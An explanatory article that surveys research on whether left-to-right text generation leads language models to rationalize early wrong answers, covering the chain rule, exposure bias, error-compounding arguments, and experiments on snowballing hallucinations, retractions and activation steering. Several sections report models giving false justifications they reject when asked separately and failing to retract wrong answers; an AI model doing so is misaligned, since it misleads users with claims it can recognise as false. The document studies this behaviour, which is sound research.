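# Does Left-to-Right Generation Make Language Models Rationalize Their Early Mistakes?

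## How a text generator commits to words, and what counts as rationalizing a mistake

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate what is likely to come next in a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Most of these models write from left to right, one small piece at a time, and cannot erase what they have written. Some researchers suspect that a model that starts with a wrong answer will go on to produce arguments for it, because the wrong answer is now part of the text it has to continue. Others attribute this behavior to the text the model learned from, the way it handles its own words, or its failure to detect the error.

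### One token at a time

Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about three-quarters of a word per token in English. The prefix is the text already in place when the model predicts the next token. It includes the user's question and everything the model has written so far.

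*Autoregressive text generation* illustrates one round of generation, starting from the words "Every effort moves you". The model scores how well each token in its vocabulary would fit next, and the program around the model turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). If it picks a comma, it adds the comma to the end of the text, and the next round starts from the longer text. This continues until the model produces an "end of text" token or the program reaches a length limit. Engineers call this process autoregressive generation because the model's output becomes part of its input.

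In symbols, the probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, … , y_T to a question x is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, … , y_T₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, regardless of how they were produced. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45%. With sampling, nearly half of its answers will start with "No", even though the model's calculation up to that point was identical every time. The "No" then becomes part of the prefix for every later token, just like the question.

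Chat models generate text the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software turns a conversation into one long sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where the user's message stops and the assistant's begins. A developer can therefore write the first words of the assistant's message and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. Reasoning models use the same loop to write long working before they answer, though the user may never see that working.

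Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, conclude that in left-to-right generation "mistakes are permanent". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) likewise treats it as a structural weakness that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". Both are right that the mistaken tokens stay in the text, but the model doesn't have to stand by them. The generation loop permits "Sorry, that was wrong" as readily as any other continuation, so whether the model corrects itself depends on how probable it makes those words.

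A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks, guesses all of them at once, keeps some of the guesses and repeats, so the end of a sentence may be in place before its beginning. But Kuleshov and colleagues point out that the standard version never revises a position once it has filled it. Revision requires an addition such as remasking, which blanks out some of the filled positions so that the model can predict them again. A model with remasking could write "No", fill in the reasons after it, and then go back and change the "No".

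### Three ways to go on after a wrong "No"

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the Brooklyn Bridge opened before the Eiffel Tower. The bridge opened in 1883 and the tower in 1889, so the correct answer is yes. But the model's first token is "No", and it now has to continue from there.

The model might continue, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and the Brooklyn Bridge only in 1893." The date for the bridge is false, but if it were true, "No" would be the right answer.

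It might instead write: "The bridge opened in 1883 and the tower in 1889, so my 'No' was wrong. The bridge came first."

Or the model might write, "The bridge opened in 1883, and the tower followed in 1889." Both dates are correct and contradict its earlier "No", which the model neither corrects nor mentions.

The continuation with the false date may be rationalization, which here means supporting an answer because it has already been given, using support the model would reject if asked about it separately. Both parts of this definition need checking. To check whether the model would reject the support, a researcher opens a new conversation and asks when the Brooklyn Bridge opened. If the model replies "1883", it has rejected its own evidence. If it replies "1893", the "No" followed from a false belief that the explanation reported accurately, so an error the model cannot recognize does not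 count as rationalization. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule to snowballing, its term for an early false statement that leads to further false statements the model would not otherwise make. The paper counts a false claim only if the model rejects it when shown that claim separately.

The "because" in the definition is harder to establish. Philosophers have met the same difficulty with people. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, define rationalization as a search for reasons that starts from a favored conclusion and is distorted by an irrelevant factor, such as "overcommitment to what you said yesterday". They suggest asking whether the person would have kept the conclusion without this justification, with another one or with none, and whether the person would have found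 the justification good enough without favoring the conclusion. Both questions carry over to a model. A researcher can block the false date and see whether another false reason replaces it, or delete the "No" from the prefix and see whether the false date disappears. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat the answers as diagnostic signs, neither necessary nor sufficient for rationalization.

They also require some sincerity, so a deliberate lie doesn't count as a rationalization. The definition used here drops that requirement because nobody can check a model's sincerity by reading its output. It therefore covers a model that writes 1893 while its internal state represents 1893 as false, although this is a different fault from drifting into treating 1893 as true.

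The model may instead be defending an answer it was leaning towards before it wrote "No". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "implicit post-hoc rationalization" for a model that leans towards an answer before writing anything and then builds reasoning to match. In that case, deleting the "No" would not remove the leaning. But *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that a later explanation doesn't prove the reason existed earlier. If a random draw produced the "No", there may have been no reason for it.

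The continuation that admits the mistake is a retraction. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) defines a retraction as an immediate acknowledgment that the answer was wrong, whether or not the right answer follows. "My 'No' was wrong, and I am not sure of the dates" would qualify. The continuation with two correct dates would not, because it doesn't say that the "No" was wrong. The grading instructions in *Features as Rewards* (2026) require a retraction to state exactly which claim it withdraws, so contradicting the claim is not enough.

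Silent revision means changing earlier text so that the finished output shows no sign of the error. An ordinary left-to-right model cannot do this, but it can come close. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) separate recoveries in which the model names its error from those in which it reaches the right answer without acknowledging the error. In the second kind, the error stays in the text, where a careful reader can find it. A reasoning model may also write "No" in its hidden working, retract it there, and show the user only "Yes", so the user sees no sign of the error even though the model erased nothing.

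### Four candidate causes

The term *generation order* covers both the answer coming before the reasons and the model's inability to erase that answer. Zhang and colleagues note that English speakers usually say "yes" or "no" before they explain, and they expect models to copy the habit. Once the word is in the context, a coherent text needs a justification that fits it. If generation order is the main cause, then with training, knowledge and apparent authorship held fixed, a model should produce fewer false justifications when it can delete the "No", or when it has to write the two dates before it answers. The generation loop processes the model's own tokens in the same way as any others, so generation order alone gives no reason to expect a difference between the model's wrong "No" and the same "No" from a user.

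The cause may instead be the training data. Most writers correct their mistakes before they publish, so the data mostly contains "No" followed by reasons for "no". On this view, the model has learned to defend whatever is in the prefix. Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, describe a subtler problem. Standard training weights each sequence by how often it occurs in the data, which leaves the model's behavior after a prefix that never occurs there essentially undetermined. An unusual mistake creates such a prefix, and the model has not learned either to defend the mistake or to withdraw it. If either account is right, adding examples of wrong statements followed by withdrawals should make retractions more common without any change to the generation loop, and a diffusion model trained on the old text should have no particular tendency to retract errors.

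*Treating text as its own* depends on the markers in the chat format that separate the user's messages from the model's. During training, a model may learn to assess text that follows the user's marker and to continue text that follows its own. It would then behave somewhat like people who put more into a failing plan because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. If so, the model should correct a wrong sentence more often when that sentence is moved from the assistant's message to the user's and nothing else changes.

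With *ignorance of the error*, a new author, a different order, the ability to delete text and training in how to apologize should all fail to correct the false date. The model needs someone to supply the right one. Yang and Jia distinguish what a model has stored, as shown by its answers to separate questions, from its momentary belief, which is what its internal state represents as true while it is writing. A model could have 1883 stored and still treat 1893 as true in mid-answer. Only a gap in the stored knowledge rules out rationalization, because a lapse in momentary belief may be the form that rationalization takes inside the model.

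These causes can also work together. Being unable to delete earlier words may do harm only because the training text contains so few examples of writers retracting what they said. Likewise, the ability to delete would not help a model that has never learned when to use it.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

An experiment that separated the causes would change one factor at a time and keep the rest still.

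| Factor | Settings to compare | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | A delete action, or none | Network, size, training text, errors and corrections seen in training |
| Order | Answer first, or reasons first | Question, stored knowledge, amount of text allowed |
| Training data | With or without withdrawn errors | Generation loop, total amount of training |
| Apparent author | The model's message, or the user's | Wording of the error, its position, whether a new message starts after it |
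| Stored knowledge | Facts the model gets right when asked alone, or gets wrong | Form of the question, everything else in the prefix |

Comparing an ordinary model with a diffusion model does not isolate the effect of erasing, because the two differ in other ways. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, matched them closely, training both on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories for 20,000 steps, with the same number of layers and the same hardware. The models still differed in which positions each token could draw on and in what the training rewarded. The diffusion model also needed an extra component to track how much of the text was still masked, and it had 162.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against 123.6 million. If one model rationalized less, any of these differences might be the reason.

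*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) offers a closer match. It keeps the left-to-right machinery but has the model predict editing actions: insert a token, move the cursor, delete, or stop. A simple program applies these actions to a page. The model still predicts one action after another, but it can remove a word it has already written. However, the model's input is its history of actions, not the page, so a deleted "No" disappears from the page but stays in the input. A thorough experiment would also need a version in which deleting a word removes it from the input.

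Diab's training recipe creates another problem for comparing models that can delete tokens with models that can't. To teach deletion, the recipe gives each token a 5% chance of having a wrong token inserted before it, and trains the model to delete the wrong token but not to generate it. The model therefore sees thousands of corrected errors during training. An otherwise identical model that can't delete should see the same errors, retracted in words. Otherwise the two models would differ in their training data as well as in their ability to delete.

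Apparent authorship is hard to isolate for a different reason. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts an identical error in either the user's message or the model's, and keeps the other words the same, to distinguish a model that cannot correct the error from one that can but does not. Tsui acknowledges that this changes both the role and the position in the conversation. The model starts a new message after a user's error, but is partway through a message after its own. Closing the model's message after the error and opening a new one would help separate the effect of role from that of position.

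A test also needs a source of errors. A mistake the model made by itself may simply reflect ignorance, and a planted one may be something the model would never have written. Researchers could avoid both problems by sampling answers and picking questions on which a model sometimes opens with "Yes" and sometimes with "No" but reliably gets the underlying facts right when asked about them separately. The model would then have written both openings itself, and only one would be wrong. Researchers could have it continue from each opening with everything else unchanged. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) uses a similar control in a diffusion model, swapping only the written rationale and holding the prompt, evidence, timing and decoding method fixed.

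The researchers would count false justifications that the model rejects when asked about them separately, open retractions, uncorrected contradictions and silent revisions. Silent revisions leave no trace in the finished text, so the researchers would have to save every intermediate draft. If the model with a delete key produces fewer false justifications than a twin trained on the same corrections in words, then being unable to delete text causes some of them. If the twins produce false justifications at similar rates, and both produce fewer than models that never saw a correction, the training data is the better explanation.

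## What the mathematics of left-to-right prediction implies

A basic rule of probability shows that generating text from left to right does not prevent a model from correcting its earlier errors. The best-known mathematical argument against left-to-right generation is that small errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certainly wrong, but this assumes that the model never corrects them.

### The chain rule leaves room for retractions

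The formula in the previous section is an instance of the chain rule of probability, which also applies to a whole text x, including the question. By this rule, p(x) is the product of the factors p(x_t | x₁, … , x_t₋₁), one for each token. Each factor after the first is a ratio. For example, the probability of the second token given the first is the probability of the pair divided by the probability of the first token. Multiplying the factors cancels everything except the probability of the full text. This works for any distribution over texts, so any model of sequences has an equivalent that predicts one token at a time, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

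If every wrong answer in a library of text were retracted two sentences later, a left-to-right model that matched the library's distribution would retract every wrong answer it gave. Left-to-right order alone therefore does not rule out self-correction. But the chain rule guarantees only that the right next-token probabilities exist, and a real network may be unable to compute them or may never learn them.

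### What a perfect learner does after a wrong answer

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 texts that answer the Brooklyn Bridge question with "No", and 200 of them later retract it. The fraction that retract, r, is 2%, and a model that learned this data perfectly would retract its own "No" with probability r. Adding 9,600 texts that say "No" and then retract it would raise r to 9,800 out of 19,600, or 50%, without changing how the model generates text.

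Editing keeps r small in published prose. Suppose writers make 100 mistakes in their drafts, delete 90 before publication, and openly retract one of the remaining ten further down the page. They have corrected 91% of their mistakes, but a model trained only on the published pages learns an r of 10%. These numbers are invented, and the real r varies with the rest of the prefix. A perfect learner would retract more often in text that resembles a live conversation than in text that resembles an encyclopedia. Developers train chat models further after this first stage, which can raise or lower r.

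A perfect learner can rationalize even if none of the writers it learned from did. Suppose 95% of writers know that the bridge opened in 1883 and answer "Yes", while 5% sincerely believe it opened in 1893 and answer "No". Asked only for the date, the model gives 1883 in 95% of cases. But it also opens 5% of its answers with "No", and it then continues with 1893 because every text it learned from with that opening does. If a researcher deletes the "No", the probability of 1893 falls back to 5%. The "No" therefore causes the model to support its answer with a date it would otherwise rarely give.

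A diffusion model that matched the same texts would also produce "No" together with 1893 in 5% of its answers, whichever it filled in first. In this example the false justification comes from the training data, so changing the order of generation would not remove it.

### Where the first mistake comes from

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false statements to the fitting of a model to text, whatever the order of prediction. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. The test set is half valid statements and half errors drawn at random, and the classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They show that

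error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data. Both corrections are small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model is well calibrated. Part of the reasoning is that if the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate it.

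Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to classify as true or false and therefore hard to generate correctly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contains no errors. They consider writing one word at a time no more significant in a model than in a human speaker, but they accept that a particular architecture can cause additional errors.

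The result supports the view that ignorance is a source of wrong answers, but it doesn't cover what a model does after giving one. It also doesn't account for the limits of computation, which make the order of writing matter.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that, if the network stores its numbers with limited precision, a class of circuits called TC⁰ can simulate that pass. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines TC⁰ circuits as networks of simple gates, some of which check whether enough of their inputs are on. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the size of the input, and the longest path through the circuit can't grow at all. A TC⁰ circuit can therefore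 perform many operations at once, but only a fixed number in sequence.

Suppose a user lists two-way flights and asks whether some chain of them connects two airports. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), computer scientists commonly conjecture that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve this problem in general. If they are right, a transformer that has to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" will get some of these questions wrong, however well it has been trained.

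Writing out the steps before the answer relaxes the limit, because each new token feeds the result of one pass into the next. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with enough written steps, a transformer can solve problems that must be worked through in sequence. However, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that the model is still confined to TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

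*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in practice. Models had to look up entries in a table of numbers and keep a running total. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn, while R1, the version that reasons in writing, completed more than 100.

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they give no error rate for any particular question. They also have little bearing on the Brooklyn Bridge question, which only requires recalling two dates and comparing them. For the flight question, they explain why "No" might be wrong but not why the model would defend it. Once the model has written out a route between the airports, it has all the information it needs to retract the "No". The same is true of a masked diffusion model that settles the answer in its first pass and never revisits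 it.

### Does accuracy have to decay with length?

Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, called left-to-right language models "doomed" in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. He supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He said this could not be fixed "without a major redesign". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

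Write p for the probability of getting one step right, so that the probability of getting t steps right is pᵗ. The length H at which success falls to a chosen level s follows from setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, s = 0.5:

- With p = 0.99, H = −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.
- With p = 0.999, H = −0.6931 / −0.0010005, or about 693 steps.

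Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula and find it hopeful, because improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, independent of the others. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted poorly because accuracy stayed near 100% on short tasks and then fell, but more slowly in the long run than an exponential would.

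Raju and Netrapalli attribute the errors to small inaccuracies in how the model weighs earlier tokens, which accumulate until the model produces a wrong token. Their formula fitted nearly every case, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition until they made the model follow a fixed procedure. They also suggest that committing to a token can prevent errors, because choosing one definite symbol discards the small inaccuracies behind it.

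*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) questions the assumption that every token has the same error rate. It proposes that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text. For example, if a 1,000-token text has ten key tokens, each with a 5% chance of error, and the other tokens are always right, the whole text is correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a text ten times as long has only twice as many key tokens, its probability is 36%. It would be 0.6% if the shorter text's overall risk were spread evenly over its tokens and the longer text had the same error rate per token. In the bridge example, "No" would be a key token and most of the words after it would not.

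The assumption that the model never corrects an error matters more than the assumption of a constant error rate. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) drops the constant rate and requires only that the chance of a serious error never falls below some minimum. Exponential decay still follows, but the proof also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. The decay slows when Majumdar adds a checker that detects a faulty prefix and replaces it with a sound one.

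Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests testing a model of errors that allows recovery, but reports no results. In the simplest version, a text on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a text that has gone wrong recovers with probability c. The probability of being on track then settles at c / (e + c), whereas in LeCun's curve, where c is zero, it falls to zero. If e is 1%, the probability settles at 91% when c is 10% and at 9% when c is 0.1%.

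His definition of e has the same issue. A token takes a text outside the set of correct answers only if no acceptable continuation remains. If "No. Sorry, that was wrong: yes" counts as acceptable, the opening "No" does not take the text outside that set. The decay argument therefore cannot show that models fail to correct themselves, because that is one of its assumptions.

### Training on correct prefixes, generating from one's own

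During training, a model predicts each token from a prefix that someone else wrote, but during generation the prefix includes tokens the model produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They worry that one odd token will make the prefix unlike the training text, and that the model will then make more errors, which make the prefix even less like that text.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that training on true prefixes follows from the chain rule and the usual goal of making the training texts as probable as possible. A model that fully achieved that goal would write prefixes indistinguishable from those it was trained on. Schmidt therefore treats exposure bias as a failure to generalize beyond the training texts.

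Early measurements differed on how much exposure bias matters. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue prefixes written either by people or by the model itself. Human prefixes improved the continuations by only about 1%, and the gap did not widen with longer prefixes. Shuffling the words of a human prefix lowered one measure of quality by 6% to 10%, but the effect faded as the model kept writing. The researchers called this self-recovery.

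Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. If a model's average error per token on human prefixes is ε, then its total error over T tokens of its own writing should lie between Tε, with no accumulation, and T²ε in the worst case. They measured growth close to the worst case in texts of up to 512 tokens. When the model always chose the most probable token, its error was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation. With plain sampling, it was 39% higher. One text written by the first method kept repeating the same sentence about a naval blockade.

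The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. He and colleagues mostly used sampling and scored short continuations, while Arora and colleagues added up error over much longer texts. Both studies tested small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and neither measured whether a model withdraws a false claim. In the 2019 experiments, recovery meant a return to fluent prose. In one continuation that He and colleagues printed, an Australian air marshal has a job at "Moth City" and flies Japanese fighters, and the text contains no correction.

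Rohatgi and colleagues have since worked out when errors should grow with length. If one of the models a developer can train matches the true distribution of texts, next-token training finds a good model, and the guarantee does not weaken for longer texts. Real text is probably too complex for any of them to match exactly. In that case, even if the best available model is close to the true distribution, next-token training may pick one whose squared distance from that distribution grows in proportion to text length. Ignoring constant factors, if the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, the chosen model's could be 0.1 over 1,000 tokens.

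Any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token faces this barrier. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. They also prove, for a simple class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can remove the growth entirely. But the better model that training fails to find also generates from left to right, so the amplification comes from how training selects among left-to-right models rather than from the order of generation.

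Exposure bias also appears in newer models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) examines Qwen3-4B, a small model that learned to reason from texts written by larger ones. As its own text grew longer, its predictions drifted further from those it made on its teachers' text. The teachers' predictions also drifted when they had to continue the small model's text, so a stronger model is not necessarily a reliable guide after a weaker one has gone wrong. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proves an upper limit on exposure bias in this kind of training, but only if the teacher's texts cover the prefixes the student will reach, a condition that can fail when the student makes an unusual mistake.

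Changing the order of writing does not remove the mismatch between training and use, because masked diffusion models have it too. *MemDLM* (2026) compares how well such a model fills in blanks when the surrounding words are correct and when the model has supplied them itself. The model does worse with its own words, and the gap grows steeply during generation.

Exposure bias is a poor explanation for why a model defends a wrong "No". It predicts erratic behavior after prefixes unlike anything in the training data, but answers that open with "No" are very common in that data.

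## Tests on models' own wrong answers

The claim that language models defend their early mistakes comes mainly from a 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues on ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. Later researchers measured how often models take back a wrong answer and how often one false claim follows another. All of these studies used errors the models had made themselves rather than planted ones.

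### False reasons that the model rejects elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and every number in it is. Another asks whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and no such senator exists. The third lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another, and the correct answer is always no. A model probably cannot answer these questions in a single pass through its network. To justify a wrong answer, it also has to give a specific false detail that researchers can check, such as a factor, a senator's name or a flight.

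The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's, so both models usually answered before giving any reasoning. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%, and they followed every wrong answer with a justification. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 answers that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685.

The researchers then opened a new session and asked the same model about the supporting claim alone, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 said it was not. Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected an average of 87% of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own.

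| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |

(The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, which does not match its own counts. With 64%, ChatGPT's average would be 66%.)

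The averages combine sets with very different results. ChatGPT accepted most of its false factors when asked about them separately, so most of its bad factorizations count as ignorance rather than snowballing. The flight questions are better evidence of snowballing, because the prompt contains all the necessary facts and checking a flight only requires finding it in a list. Both models invented flights, then rejected them almost every time when asked about them in a new session.

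Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, hardly changed these results. Zhang and colleagues also saw GPT-4 admit its mistake partway through a few answers, and suggested training models to do this more often.

### Could a habit of answering "No" explain the result?

All questions in a set have the same correct answer, and the correct answer to every follow-up question about a false claim is "No", as with "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" and "Is City K to City G a valid flight?" A model that always answered "No" to these follow-ups would appear to recognize all of its errors. Ruling this out would have required checking that the model also accepted true claims, such as real divisors of composite numbers. Zhang and colleagues report no such check.

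Models of that period did tend to give the same answer whatever the number. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) added 500 composite numbers to the same 500 primes. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, so it scored 51% on the mixed set. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a similar test, in which the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A set that contains only primes therefore measures a model's default guess as much as its arithmetic, and GPT-4's 75% error rate on the primes is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

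A default answer to questions about primes does not prove that the models had one for questions about divisibility, and some evidence suggests that they did not. ChatGPT accepted 63% of its false factors, so it had no general habit of answering "No". In one printed example, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately, it correctly confirmed that Hale represented New Hampshire, denied that he attended Pennsylvania, and named Bowdoin College instead. A bias towards "No" cannot explain how it named the right college, but could still account for some of the 93% of false factors that GPT-4 rejected.

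If GPT-4 opens with "No" whatever the number is, then it has not found a factor before it answers, and it chooses the factors it lists afterwards to fit that answer. The habit therefore casts doubt on only one part of the finding, that GPT-4 could have recognized those factors as false.

Chen and colleagues also found a case in which an initial "No" did not lead to false reasons. When told to reason step by step, the March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards. In their example, it reasoned correctly to the conclusion that 17077 is prime but did not withdraw the "No". This is the same kind of uncorrected contradiction as answering "No" about the Brooklyn Bridge and then giving two correct dates.

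### Reasoning before the answer

Zhang and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to the end of each question, which led the models to reason before they answered. Out of 1,500 answers, GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58, and ChatGPT's from 902 to 141. Both models now got every senator question right.

In 55 of the 58 cases (95%) where GPT-4 still went wrong, it made a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. ChatGPT did so in 123 of 141 cases (87%). Zhang and colleagues stress these high percentages as a sign that the problem persists, but the number of such cases had fallen from 1,086 to 55 for GPT-4. The prompt prevented most of the initial mistakes but did little to stop the models from building on the ones that remained. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were only two, and then used the nonexistent flight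 in its route.

The prompt also gives the model far more computation before it has to answer, so this test does not isolate the effect of generation order. The model may have been unable to find the answer without working it out first, which would explain the improvement equally well.

More recent experiments have had mixed results on whether models do better when they answer before reasoning or after. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to structure a model's reasoning about a car wash puzzle stopped helping when the model had to state its conclusion first. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model that had to pick one of several statements about an image did better when it answered first. Answering first changed 39 of 500 answers, correcting 29 and making eight correct answers wrong. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) also reports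 gains from telling models without built-in reasoning to answer immediately and justify the answer afterwards. It suggests that the instruction itself may help, apart from any reasoning the model writes.

The first mistake is likely to occur in different places in the image task and the flight problems. If a question needs several steps, an immediate answer is often a guess. If the model can find the answer in one pass, reasoning first can lead it to write something false about a wrong option and then choose that option. Earlier text influences later text in both cases, so putting the reasons first does not remove the problem.

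Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Zhang's three question sets on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may make too few mistakes on them to study. In *GraphOmni* (2025), Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o4-mini scored between 91% and 99% when asked whether two points in a network are connected, while random guessing scored 66% to 71%. But its networks differ from Zhang's, and it does not test how models justify their wrong answers.

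*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) comes closer, with reasoning models. The researchers had a model answer using only the first step of its reasoning, to see whether that step led to the right answer. When it led to a wrong one, the model's final answer after full reasoning was usually wrong too. But a hard question can cause both a bad first step and a bad final answer. The researchers also left out the separate check, so some of the bad first steps may reflect what the model believed.

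### How often models take an answer back

Yang and Jia avoided the yes/no problem by testing the model's knowledge with open questions. They used three small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Typically, they asked a model to name a politician born in New York City. If it answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born and what she does. They kept the wrong answer only if these replies contradicted it, for example by giving Chicago as her birthplace. In a second set of questions, they asked for a child of a named parent, such as Joe Jackson, the father of Michael Jackson.

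The researchers then put each wrong answer back at the start of the model's message and let the model continue. They measured recall, the share of these wrong answers that the model retracted.

| Model | Recall on birthplace questions | Recall on celebrity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13% | 1.5% |

The share of the models' retractions that withdrew a wrong answer ranged from 77% to 99%. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, retracted 53% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions.

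Even these figures overstate how often the models retracted their answers. The researchers used another language model as the judge and instructed it to count any mention of a conflicting fact as a retraction. In one example from the instructions, a model is asked for a football manager born in Sydney, names Guus Hiddink, and adds that he was born in Melbourne, near Sydney. This counted as a retraction, although the response includes no statement that the answer was wrong.

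Failing to retract an answer is also different from defending it. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B ended its sentence or its message straight after the name 74% of the time, without giving any reasons. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, which forced the model to go on, recall rose from 26% to 57%. Recall also varied with the wording of the question, from 46% when it began "Can you name" to 6% when it ended "Just name one". Since the model and its left-to-right generation stayed the same, much of its failure to retract on these questions must come from learned habits about how long an answer should be.

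But length is only part of the explanation. Adding "is" made no difference on the celebrity questions, and Qwen2.5 retracted only 11% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions even though it hardly ever stopped after the name.

### Do models know that they are wrong at the time?

A model that doesn't retract a wrong answer might represent the answer as false without retracting it, or it might represent the answer as true while it is writing. Yang and Jia tried to distinguish these possibilities with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers its network computes for each token). They trained the probe on 2,400 trivia and science questions paired with answers, half right and half wrong. None of this material involved retractions. They then applied the probe to the activations just after the model's own answers to the birthplace and celebrity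 questions.

The probe was poor at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, even though the model could do so when asked separately. The probe was much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that it detects the model's momentary belief, which often conflicts with what the model has stored. This belief differs from ordinary uncertainty, since the three measures of uncertainty they tried, including how often five sampled answers agreed, predicted retraction little better than chance.

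To test whether the belief causes the retraction, they changed it. They took the average activation after right answers in the trivia set and subtracted the average after wrong ones, which gave a direction v. They then shifted the model's activation h at the last token of its answer:

h′ = h ± αv

The number α sets the size of the shift. Subtracting v, which pushes the model towards treating the answer as false, made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers. Adding v reduced retractions almost to zero. The shift affected right answers as well as wrong ones. On the birthplace questions, Llama's precision fell from 90% to 52%, so nearly half of its retractions withdrew a correct answer.

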